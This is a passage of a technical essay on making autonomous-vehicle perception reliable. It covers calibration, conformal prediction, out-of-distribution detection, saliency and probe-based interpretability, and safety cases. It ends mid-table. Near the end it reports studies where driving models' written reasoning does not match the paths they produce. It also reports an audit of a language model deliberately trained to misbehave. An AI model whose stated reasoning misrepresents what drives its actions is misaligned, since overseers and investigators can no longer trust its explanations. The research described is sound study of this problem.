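*Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, distinguishes noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Collecting more similar images does not remove sensor noise or motion blur, so getting a clearer image of a blurred pedestrian needs a better camera or a slower car. Gaps in knowledge shrink with more data, so if the training images contain no e-scooter riders, the team can photograph some.

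A network can learn to estimate the noise alongside its main output. Suppose it predicts the position of a box's edge in pixels. The training program can use the error score

L = (y − f(x))² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

where y is the true position, f(x) is the predicted one, and σ is the size of error that the network expects on that image. If the prediction is 2 pixels off, σ = 1 gives a score of 2.0, σ = 2 gives 1.2 and σ = 4 gives 1.5. Training lowers the score, so it pushes σ towards the typical size of the error. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, cite earlier evidence that such estimates are related to an object's distance, how much of it is hidden and the quality of the image. But training adjusts σ only on the training images, so it can be far too small on an image unlike them.

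### Why raw confidence misleads

To identify the type of object, a classifier computes a score for each class, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background give the pedestrian class e⁴ / (e⁴ + e + 1), or about 94 percent. Nothing ensures that 94 percent of such answers are correct, even though the result looks like a probability. The shares must also add up to 100 percent, so if a network with only these three classes is shown a horse, it still has to divide 100 percent among them and may give nearly all of it to one class. Henne and colleagues note that larger and more complex networks have tended to be more overconfident.

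Engineers can check confidence against results. They sort detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − share correct_b|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Confidence range | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
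|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 86% | 10 points | 5 points |

The calibration error is 9 percent. A low calibration error does not necessarily make a detector useful. In this example, 750 of the 1,000 detections are correct. If the detector gave all 1,000 a confidence of 75 percent, its calibration error would be zero, but the car could not use those scores to separate correct detections from incorrect ones. Calibration error also leaves out missed objects, because if the network draws no box around the man in the dark coat, there is no confidence to check.

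Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every score by a constant T before the conversion. Engineers choose T on held-out images so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. With T = 2, the scores above become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 94 to 74 percent. The order of the classes stays the same.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested how well such corrections hold up. They used nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, and set aside 40 percent of its validation scenes for calibration. They then tested the detectors on the remaining scenes, both as recorded and with ten kinds of artificial corruption. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated on Boston and tested on Singapore. The table gives calibration errors for the camera-based detector, with a separate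 correction for each class of object:

| Correction | Ordinary scenes | Corrupted scenes | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Isotonic regression replaces the single constant with a rising, step-shaped curve that engineers fit to past results. The familiarity measure, which Beemelmanns and colleagues introduced, compares the network's internal description of an object with its descriptions of correctly detected training objects.

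After temperature scaling, the error in the network's confidence was almost twice as high on corrupted images. The scaled confidence was then less accurate than the unscaled confidence was in ordinary scenes. This is expected because T is the same for clear and corrupted images. The familiarity measure helped with the change of city but made little difference under corruption, where a team would need it most.

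### Running several networks

Models that fit the training data equally well should disagree where their knowledge has gaps. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. If five networks give 95, 30, 70, 15 and 90 percent for "pedestrian", the average is 60 percent and the wide spread is a warning, even though two of the networks would have looked confident on their own.

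Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. If engineers leave it on while the car drives and run the network several times on the same image, each run switches off a different set of neurons, so the outputs vary.

Both methods slow the network down by a factor equal to the number of samples, according to Henne and colleagues. If one run takes 40 milliseconds, six runs in a row take 240, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 metres instead of 0.6. Six processors could do the work in parallel, but the carmaker would have to pay for them, power them and cool them. Engineers can also train one network to imitate an ensemble. Early versions copied only the ensemble's average answer and lost the disagreement between its members, which was the reason for having an ensemble, but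 later versions reproduce the disagreement as well.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tried an ensemble of six networks and dropout with six runs. On ordinary scenes, the camera detector's calibration error was 9.1 percent with the ensemble and 9.5 percent with dropout, compared with 8.6 percent for a single uncorrected network. Both methods also made the detector less accurate, probably because the step that merges six sets of boxes into one also merged neighbouring objects. nuScenes contains many small objects close together, such as traffic cones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these methods in crowded scenes than against measuring disagreement in general.

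Agreement can mislead as well, because six networks that share a blind spot and all miss the same person show no disagreement.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction measures a model's past errors and uses them to put a margin around new outputs. It works with any model and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a detector estimates the distance to each pedestrian, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance at least 90 percent of the time. The permitted failure rate, α, is then 0.1.

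The engineers collect n calibration cases that they did not use in training, measure the detector's error in each one, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. In the form of the rule in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), they then take the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the car uses a margin of 1.8 metres either side of every new estimate, so 25 metres becomes a range from 23.2 to 26.8.

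The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's error together with the calibration errors. If the new case arises in the same way as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, though its ranges will be wide.

Stricter targets need much more data, because k cannot be larger than n. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them. A rate of 1 in a million needs almost a million cases.

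A fixed margin is too wide for easy objects and too narrow for hard ones, so Ries and colleagues scaled it by σ, the network's own estimate of noise. On KITTI, a set of German road scenes, this raised the average overlap between the widened boxes and the true ones from 75 to 80 percent. They allowed each of a box's four edges to fail in 10 percent of cases, which guarantees only that at least 60 percent of boxes are right on all four edges. In tests on three data sets, between 69 and 75 percent were. In a version that also allowed for uncertainty about the object's class, they cut the permitted failures to 5 percent per edge. On KITTI, 88 percent of boxes were then right on all four edges, but the average overlap fell to 70 percent. A planner that uses such boxes gives other road users more room than they need, which is safe but can leave the car no way through a narrow street.

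These margins apply only to objects that the detector has found. To limit misses as well, engineers can use conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold below which the car ignores a detection. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) · R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed in each calibration image. With 99 images and a budget of 20 percent, R may be at most 19.2 percent. The expected share of missed objects in a new image from the same conditions is then no more than 20 percent.

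### What happens when conditions change

The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 90 percent of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day, when 94 percent of its distance ranges are correct, and 10 percent happen at night, when only 54 percent are. Overall, 90 percent of the ranges are correct, so the guarantee holds even though almost half are wrong at night. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that the standard method fell short of its target on some mixtures of 26 kinds of data. A version designed for the worst case met the target in every test, but its prediction sets were much larger than necessary.

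If conditions on the road differ from those during calibration, even the average no longer holds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured the effect on a standard detector, YOLOv8x, with a limit of 20 percent missed objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. On photographs of bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions kept misses within the limit overall, but the detector missed 25 percent of objects in fog.

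Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the budget. This came with between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night, when a car that treated them all as real could hardly move. The car would also have to recognise the condition to choose the right threshold, and the researchers could not reliably identify fog from camera images. No threshold could meet a much stricter budget, because the detector missed 11 to 18 percent of the objects at every confidence level.

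Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that these guarantees "collapse" after such a shift. They add that pedestrians' behaviour can also change, for example with traffic density or local custom. Their robust version of conformal prediction allows for a difference between the calibration data and the road, and it kept simulated vehicles safe under several shifts. Such methods still need some idea of how large the difference will be, and Taylor and colleagues note that this is usually unknown in practice.

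There is some evidence that the guarantee can hold when conditions shift. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated predictions of vehicle movements on traffic slower than 5 metres per second, with a coverage target of 90 percent. The predicted regions contained the true path 89.7 percent of the time in slow traffic and 99.8 percent in faster traffic. The faster vehicles drove straighter and were easier to predict, so the shift went in the safe direction. If the predictions were calibrated on fast traffic and then used in a town centre, coverage would probably fall. The paper also reports coverage of about 91 percent in pedestrian scenes left out of training, but it used half of each new scene for calibration, which a car arriving there for the first time could not do.

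Ries and colleagues also tested a detector on a new data set of unusual road scenes, and its coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. They too recalibrated on the new data, so the result supports recalibration but does not show whether the original guarantee would have held without it.

On this evidence, a team can rely on calibrated uncertainty in conditions for which it has labelled images, including difficult ones such as snow. The calibration may not carry over to other conditions, so the car needs a way to detect when it has entered them.

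### Recognising unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector tries to do this by giving each input a strangeness score. The simplest detectors treat an input as strange when the network's own confidence is low. Others measure how far the network's internal numbers lie from those for training images. A third type uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary road images, and flags images that this network rebuilds badly. The pedestrian braking system SMIRK uses this third type.

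*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, explains that an input can be unusual in more than one way. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have had too few training examples for the network to learn it. The car should be able to deal with the rare European sign, so a detector that only checks whether the car has left its domain is not enough.

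A network may also be uncertain about inputs that are unfamiliar but safe. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which may become uncertain under a black one although the colour is irrelevant to avoiding obstacles. Unusual inputs are harder to detect when they look almost normal than when they are wildly different. Few of the papers in the review report how long a detector takes to run, which matters in a car that has to react at once.

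Researchers usually report the share of strange inputs that a detector catches and the share of normal ones that it flags by mistake. They often combine the two in a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen strange input gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. None of these measures reflects how rare strange inputs are.

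Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of strange frames and flags 5 percent of normal ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is strange. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, contain 100 strange frames and 999,900 normal ones. The detector flags 95 of the strange frames and 49,995 of the normal ones, so only about 0.2 percent of its alarms are right, and the car gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 normal frame in 10,500.

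The same detector's alarms are right much more often when the condition is common. If it recognised rain equally well and one frame in ten were rainy, 68 percent of its alarms would be right. It could therefore be good at detecting that it has started to rain but almost useless for detecting something rare, such as a sofa in the road.

A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If frames were independent, the chance that five given frames would all trigger alarms would be about 1 in 3 million for normal frames and 77 percent for frames of a strange object. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a harmless mural may set off the detector for as long as it is in view. Waiting for five frames also takes up to half a second, or 7 metres at 50 km/h.

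### A test across four driving data sets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested a distance-based detector against a sample safety requirement. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, to assign each pixel to a class such as road or person. For each pixel, they measured how far the network's output lay from its typical output for that class, and rejected pixels beyond a chosen distance. To meet the requirement, a network had to keep its error score, based on the overlap between predicted and true areas, at or below 15 percent while still classifying at least half of the pixels.

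All three networks met the requirement on new Cityscapes images and kept at least 98 percent of the pixels. Two of the three did so on validation images from Karlsruhe. All three failed on images from the United States and Israel, where they could reach the 15 percent limit only by rejecting more than 99 percent of the pixels. They also failed on Audi's German data set, though the best network came close.

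The distance measure thus worked worst where the networks made the most errors. Stricter filtering sometimes raised one network's error score, because the filter removed correct pixels and kept wrong ones. These are also best-case figures, because Henriksson and colleagues let the distance limit vary from image to image, which a car cannot do while driving. The comparison is not entirely fair to the networks, since the data sets also differ in their cameras and, in Audi's case, in how finely people divided the labels. But carmakers change the camera position whenever they put a detector into another car model.

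The result is more encouraging for the use Henriksson and colleagues intend, which is supporting the safety life cycle during development. If a network fails on American streets, the team can collect images there, retrain and test again, or exclude those streets from the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues likewise describe uses in every phase, from checking that a training set contains no irrelevant images to deciding when a network in service needs retraining. In these uses, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an engineer's time and does not make the car brake.

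### What the car does after an alarm

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much run-time warnings could add to a numerical safety argument. In its invented example, a network may miss at most 0.2 percent of stop signs without giving a warning. The example assumes that the car is outside its intended conditions in 0.05 percent of cases and always fails there, which leaves about 0.15 percent for such misses within the intended conditions.

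Suppose an uncertainty estimate flags 85 of 200 misses in a test. The team can then be 99.99 percent confident that it flags at least 30 percent of all misses, and the permitted miss rate rises from 0.15 to 0.21 percent. If 0.1 percent of the test labels are wrong, however, the permitted rate falls to 0.11 percent, so careful labelling matters more than the warnings in this example.

Kläs and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution detectors as a last line of defence but would not count them in the calculation. A team can measure how often such a detector flags normal images, but it can't measure what share of cases outside the intended conditions the detector catches, because it has no representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues would count a check of the car's GPS position, because a team can estimate, for example, how often a car built for German roads crosses the border and how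 often GPS would reveal it.

The benefit of a warning also depends on what the car does next. Kläs and colleagues mention slowing down, switching to a less capable but proven algorithm, asking the driver to take over, and performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. They test none of these responses, and their calculation counts every flagged miss as safe. But a car that receives a warning 10 metres before a stop sign may not have time to act on it.

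How the car responds to a warning should depend on how often such warnings are wrong. Taylor and colleagues propose that if avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, the car should keep any detection whose probability of being real is at least 1 / (1 + λ). By the same reasoning, when only 0.2 percent of alarms about strange frames are right, acting on each one makes sense only if catching one strange frame is worth more than about 500 false alarms. That might be true if the car only eases off slightly, but not if it brakes hard with a lorry close behind.

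The rule of ignoring low-probability detections works only if the probabilities are accurate, and their accuracy can also change with driving conditions. In Taylor and colleagues' tests in fog, detections given a 9 percent chance of being real were real 17 percent of the time. A car that ignored every detection below 10 percent would have ignored more real objects than its designers intended.

Warnings are most useful for conditions that develop gradually and last, such as fog or nightfall. These are common enough for many of the warnings to be correct, and the car has time to slow down or hand over to the driver. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable in thickening fog but far too long when a child steps out between parked vans. For a sudden hazard, the car has to respond to the object itself, using either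 the detector or a conventional monitor that does not depend on the network's uncertainty estimate.

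## Whether looking inside a network can replace reviewing code

Robustness tests and uncertainty estimates do not involve examining the detector's inner workings, but ISO 26262 expects people to read the software they rely on. They read it in walk-throughs and inspections. Salay and colleagues said walk-throughs would need adapting for a network. In inspections, reviewers who did not write the code usually check it against a list of known kinds of mistake.

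Reviewers read code to find mistakes that tests might miss and to work out why a test failed. They can also match each requirement to the lines that carry it out and notice lines that match no requirement. The seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) describes this traceability, from requirement through code to test case, as the backbone of the evidence in a safety case. Reviewers can also predict what the code will do with inputs nobody has tried. For example, a line that applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres will apply them at 19.9 metres, 3 metres and every other distance below 20.

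Interpretability methods might serve some of these purposes for a network. Most of the methods researchers have tried on detectors explain one output at a time or look for one concept at a time.

### Maps of the pixels that matter

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it influenced the network's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. If a network computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, its gradient is (2, −1), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01.

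In a large network, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss an input that matters. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole score depends on x. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along the path from a blank input, here x = 0, to the real one, then multiplies by the distance between them. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full score.

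Other methods alter the calculation to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers. Its maps have crisp outlines, and a reviewer who saw a pedestrian's outline in one might conclude that the network had recognised the person.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) how misleading saliency maps can be. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, did not change even when every weight was random. These maps looked much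 like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

After several of the network's layers had been randomized, people could still recognize the bird from the photograph in the integrated gradients map, but the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. A reviewer judging by eye would probably have accepted it. This is a serious problem for any method meant to replace code review, because a review depends on what a person concludes from looking.

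Later researchers have refined these tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradient calculation unaltered responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew which object a correct map should highlight. On these images guided backpropagation passed as well. A method may therefore fail a test because of the images used, and passing does not prove that its maps are right.

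*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to detectors, and some developers now run them on their own methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several families of methods, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives. A team with a pedestrian detector could start by running the same method on an untrained copy and giving the assessor both sets of maps.

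### Probing for heads and legs

A map of the pixels that influenced a network's output may highlight those around a person's head, but it doesn't show that the network represents them as a head. A partial specification that describes a pedestrian by body parts also needs software that can recognise those parts. A trained detector may already represent them internally, and concept analysis is a way to check whether it does.

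Each layer of a typical image network produces a grid, with many numbers in every cell. To test whether a layer distinguishes heads from other things, engineers attach a linear probe to it. The probe multiplies each number in a cell by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 for whether the cell is part of a head. Engineers train the probe's weights on images with labelled heads and leave the network unchanged. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the layer already separates heads from other things fairly well.

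*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) applied an improved version of this method to three networks, including the large detector Mask R-CNN. The earlier version had scored below 0.05 on body parts for overlap between predicted and true areas, a score that a probe could reach by marking the whole image. Schwalbe, who worked at the supplier Continental, also grouped people by their size in the image and found that the networks represented body parts similarly at all sizes. This gives carmakers some reason to expect that a detector does not have a separate, weaker representation of a leg for people far away.

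Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, then used such probes to check two detectors against the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The probes overlapped with the true areas as follows, where 1 would be perfect:

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Leg | 0.26 | 0.25 |
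| Arm | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ankle | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The scores are low partly because the "true" areas are only lines and dots drawn between marked joints, and partly because the grid is coarse.

The check compares the probe's output with the detector's. If the probe gives a pixel the value *a* for "body part" and the detector gives it *b* for "person", one version of the rule computes an alarm value of a(1 − b). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the alarm value is 0.72, because the network seems to have found a body part but not the person it belongs to. If *b* is 0.95, the alarm value falls to 0.045.

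The check was weak as a warning system. Schwalbe and colleagues measured how often an image with a large missed area got a higher alarm than an image without one. This happened 62 to 63 percent of the time for Mask R-CNN and 67 to 70 percent for EfficientDet, where guessing would give 50 percent. They also report a setting for EfficientDet that caught at least 98 percent of the faulty images, with at least 60 percent of its alarms being right. An alarm on every image would have done about as well, because their other scores imply that nearly 60 percent of that detector's images were faulty.

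A stricter setting was more useful for engineers. At least 95 percent of its alarms were right, although it may have caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the images with the worst scores and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. A team could then add images of partly hidden people to the training set.

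The same results would be poor evidence that a detector has no such weaknesses. The check raises an alarm only if the probe finds a body part, so it raises none if the network has no trace of the man's limbs under his dark coat. A successful probe also shows only that the network contains information about heads, which the detector may not use. Engineers can test separately whether the detector uses it by shifting a layer's numbers in the direction that the probe associates with heads and measuring how the output changes. The rules also reflect their writers' assumptions about bodies, and Schwalbe and colleagues warn that this could make the resulting safety guarantees unfair to some people.

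### Tracing faults to the data

Explanations can also help reveal when a detector relies on the zebra crossing instead of the person on it. *ContextShift* (2026) cites evidence that detectors often use regions outside the object and that changing the background alone can make them miss the object. If a saliency map highlights the stripes on the road, engineers can photograph the same person on plain tarmac and see whether the detector still finds them. The map is only a reason to run this test, so a wrong map wastes no more than an afternoon.

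Reducing a detector's dependence on context may be simple. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) describes an earlier study, outside driving, that tested a detector on images with the object masked or the background masked or blurred. The researchers made the detector less dependent on context, without losing performance, by removing the context from some of the training images. They did not try to remove the dependence completely, and a carmaker might not want to, since a bus stop can help a detector recognize a half-hidden person beside it.

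Masking can also mislead, because a grey rectangle where the road used to be is an unfamiliar input, and the rectangle itself may cause a drop in the detector's score. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) raises this point and adds that measures of how well an explanation fits a detector may depend on the detector's confidence. An explanation method that looks reliable on one city's streets may therefore look worse on another's for reasons unrelated to the quality of its explanations.

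A well-documented case from driving involves a different shortcut. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a data set of about 50,000 driving samples, each pairing a recorded path with a written explanation, and trained versions of the same driving models with parts of the data removed. A model given only text about the car's speed, recent movement and route, with no camera images or explanations, planned as well as or better than one given everything. Removing the speed and route information made planning much worse.

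Some loss was expected, since a model needs a route to choose the correct turn. But a model that plans equally well without images of the road relies on the car's own movement, as did the models that scored well with blanked cameras. Song and colleagues propose a quick check for this shortcut that needs no retraining. Engineers slightly change the recorded speed or position, and a sharp drop in the planning score shows that the model depends too much on those values.

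### Whether driving models do what they write

Some recent driving models write a sentence or more of reasoning, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before they output a path. This text resembles the walk-through that networks otherwise lack, but it is useful to an assessor only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model arrived at the path. In some designs the text cannot be faithful because the path does not depend on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a practical reason for such designs, which is that writing out long reasoning takes too long in a moving car.

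In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that reason in text before producing a path. They edited this reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras.

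In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by an average of 3 percent of the camera effect. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about five times as much effect, so these models needed some text but hardly used its content. Content had more effect in Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, where rewriting the model's decision moved the path by about 0.64 metres on average, or 19 percent of the camera effect.

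Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with the path that followed it, in scenes where the model had announced a move to the left or right:

| Model and data set | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

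Neither Alpamayo model did better than chance. The measure is crude for small movements, because a car that moves slightly right around a lorry on a left-hand bend still ends up on the left. But bends in both directions should roughly cancel out, and the typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 1 centimetre apart, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

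AutoVLA's text thus describes its planned path well but hardly influences it. The text and the path may both follow from something else, such as the driving instruction the model receives. An accident investigator could use the text to learn which way the planned path went, but not why.

Manalu and colleagues also used image editing to remove the object named as the reason in a model's text, such as a stopped lorry. The new text no longer mentioned the object in any of the cases they examined. This is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new text.

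Driving can also improve without better reasoning. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had an annotator compare 200 samples from an Alpamayo model before and after training that rewarded driving performance. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. An assessor who chose between the two versions by reading their reasoning would sometimes pick the one that drives worse.

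Foutter and colleagues then trained a model with a second network, Pinocchio, that rewards reasoning for fitting the scene and for following from one step to the next. By their measure, this made the model's reasoning 18 percent more faithful than training on path errors alone did, and 4 percent more faithful than the best existing method for aligning text and action. The model also responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare situations created by image editing. The researchers acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it, because a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its path in some other way.

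### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Explanations can help engineers find faults, and engineers can check each suspected fault with an ordinary test. Using explanations to show that no faults remain is much harder, because a reviewer cannot rely on a follow-up test to correct a misleading explanation.

Suppose reviewers look at saliency maps for 300 test images and see no sign that the detector depends on the background. If they would notice every case of such dependence, they can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 percent of similar images. If they would notice only half of the cases, the limit rises to 2 percent. For most saliency methods, nobody knows what share of cases reviewers would notice. The result also covers only images like those in the sample, whereas a reviewer who reads a line of code learns what it does with every input.

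A complete understanding of the network would remove this limit, but researchers have become less hopeful of reaching it soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

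Even very small networks are difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network researchers at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 adjustable numbers. Despite substantial effort, they could not do the same for one with 432, and a pedestrian detector has millions.

Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image network, but Cammarata finds that with ordinary improvements to the design, they can make sense of 99 to 100 percent. If this holds for the detectors used in cars, reviewers could look for neurons that respond to zebra crossings and check what those neurons influence. They would still have to work out how thousands of readable neurons combine on an untested image.

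Some evidence suggests that explanations improve an audit, though it comes from language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal numbers into readable text. AI agents that could read these texts did better than other methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditors were not people, and the model always had a fault to find, so the result supports using explanations to find faults more than to approve a product.

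Carmakers could run a similar trial with human assessors. They could train some detectors on flawed data, such as images in which every pedestrian is on a zebra crossing, mix them with sound ones, and have assessors judge them with and without explanations. Suppose one detector in ten normally has such a flaw, and assessors with explanations reject two-thirds of the flawed detectors and none of the sound ones. A detector that passed would then have a 3.6 percent chance of being flawed, down from 10 percent before the review. This figure would apply only to the kinds of flaw in the trial.

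## Whether the evidence adds up to a safety case

Good results from robustness tests, uncertainty estimates and a look inside the network do not alone show that the remaining risk is low enough. Someone has to argue from these results to the safety of the car, and engineers disagree about how sound that step can be. The computer scientist John Rushby suggests that every step within a safety case should be a logical deduction, except at the lowest level, where engineers use judgement to generalise from test results. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to perception. In their template arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) rely more on informal reasoning and a systematic search for its weak points. On the statistical view, neither approach is enough without a calculation that connects the machine-learning component's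 errors to injuries.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a public safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the ML component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They also released the code and 185 gigabytes of data, so anyone can check the argument against the evidence. They followed AMLAS, which calls for 34 items such as requirements, data sets and test reports.

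When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead that the car would hit within four seconds, a small YOLO network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the area around the detection looks like the training images. If it does, and the detection also passes a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

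The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

One chain of the argument runs as follows:

| Step | Content in SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian, who may die |
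| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | Identify pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away; miss at most 7 percent within 50 metres |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain |
| Test result | 3.2 percent missed on the verification images |
| Claim | The component meets its safety requirements in this domain |

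The conclusion depends on the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues adapted their limits from earlier work, including a 93 percent accuracy target from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and confirmed in trials that this target suited SMIRK. They did not derive the 7 percent limit from a tolerable number of injuries.

For the data, they put eight human figures through 616 simulated scenarios each, and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, through 20 each. They trained on three of the figures and kept three others for the final verification. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the network led that verification, with these results:

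| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
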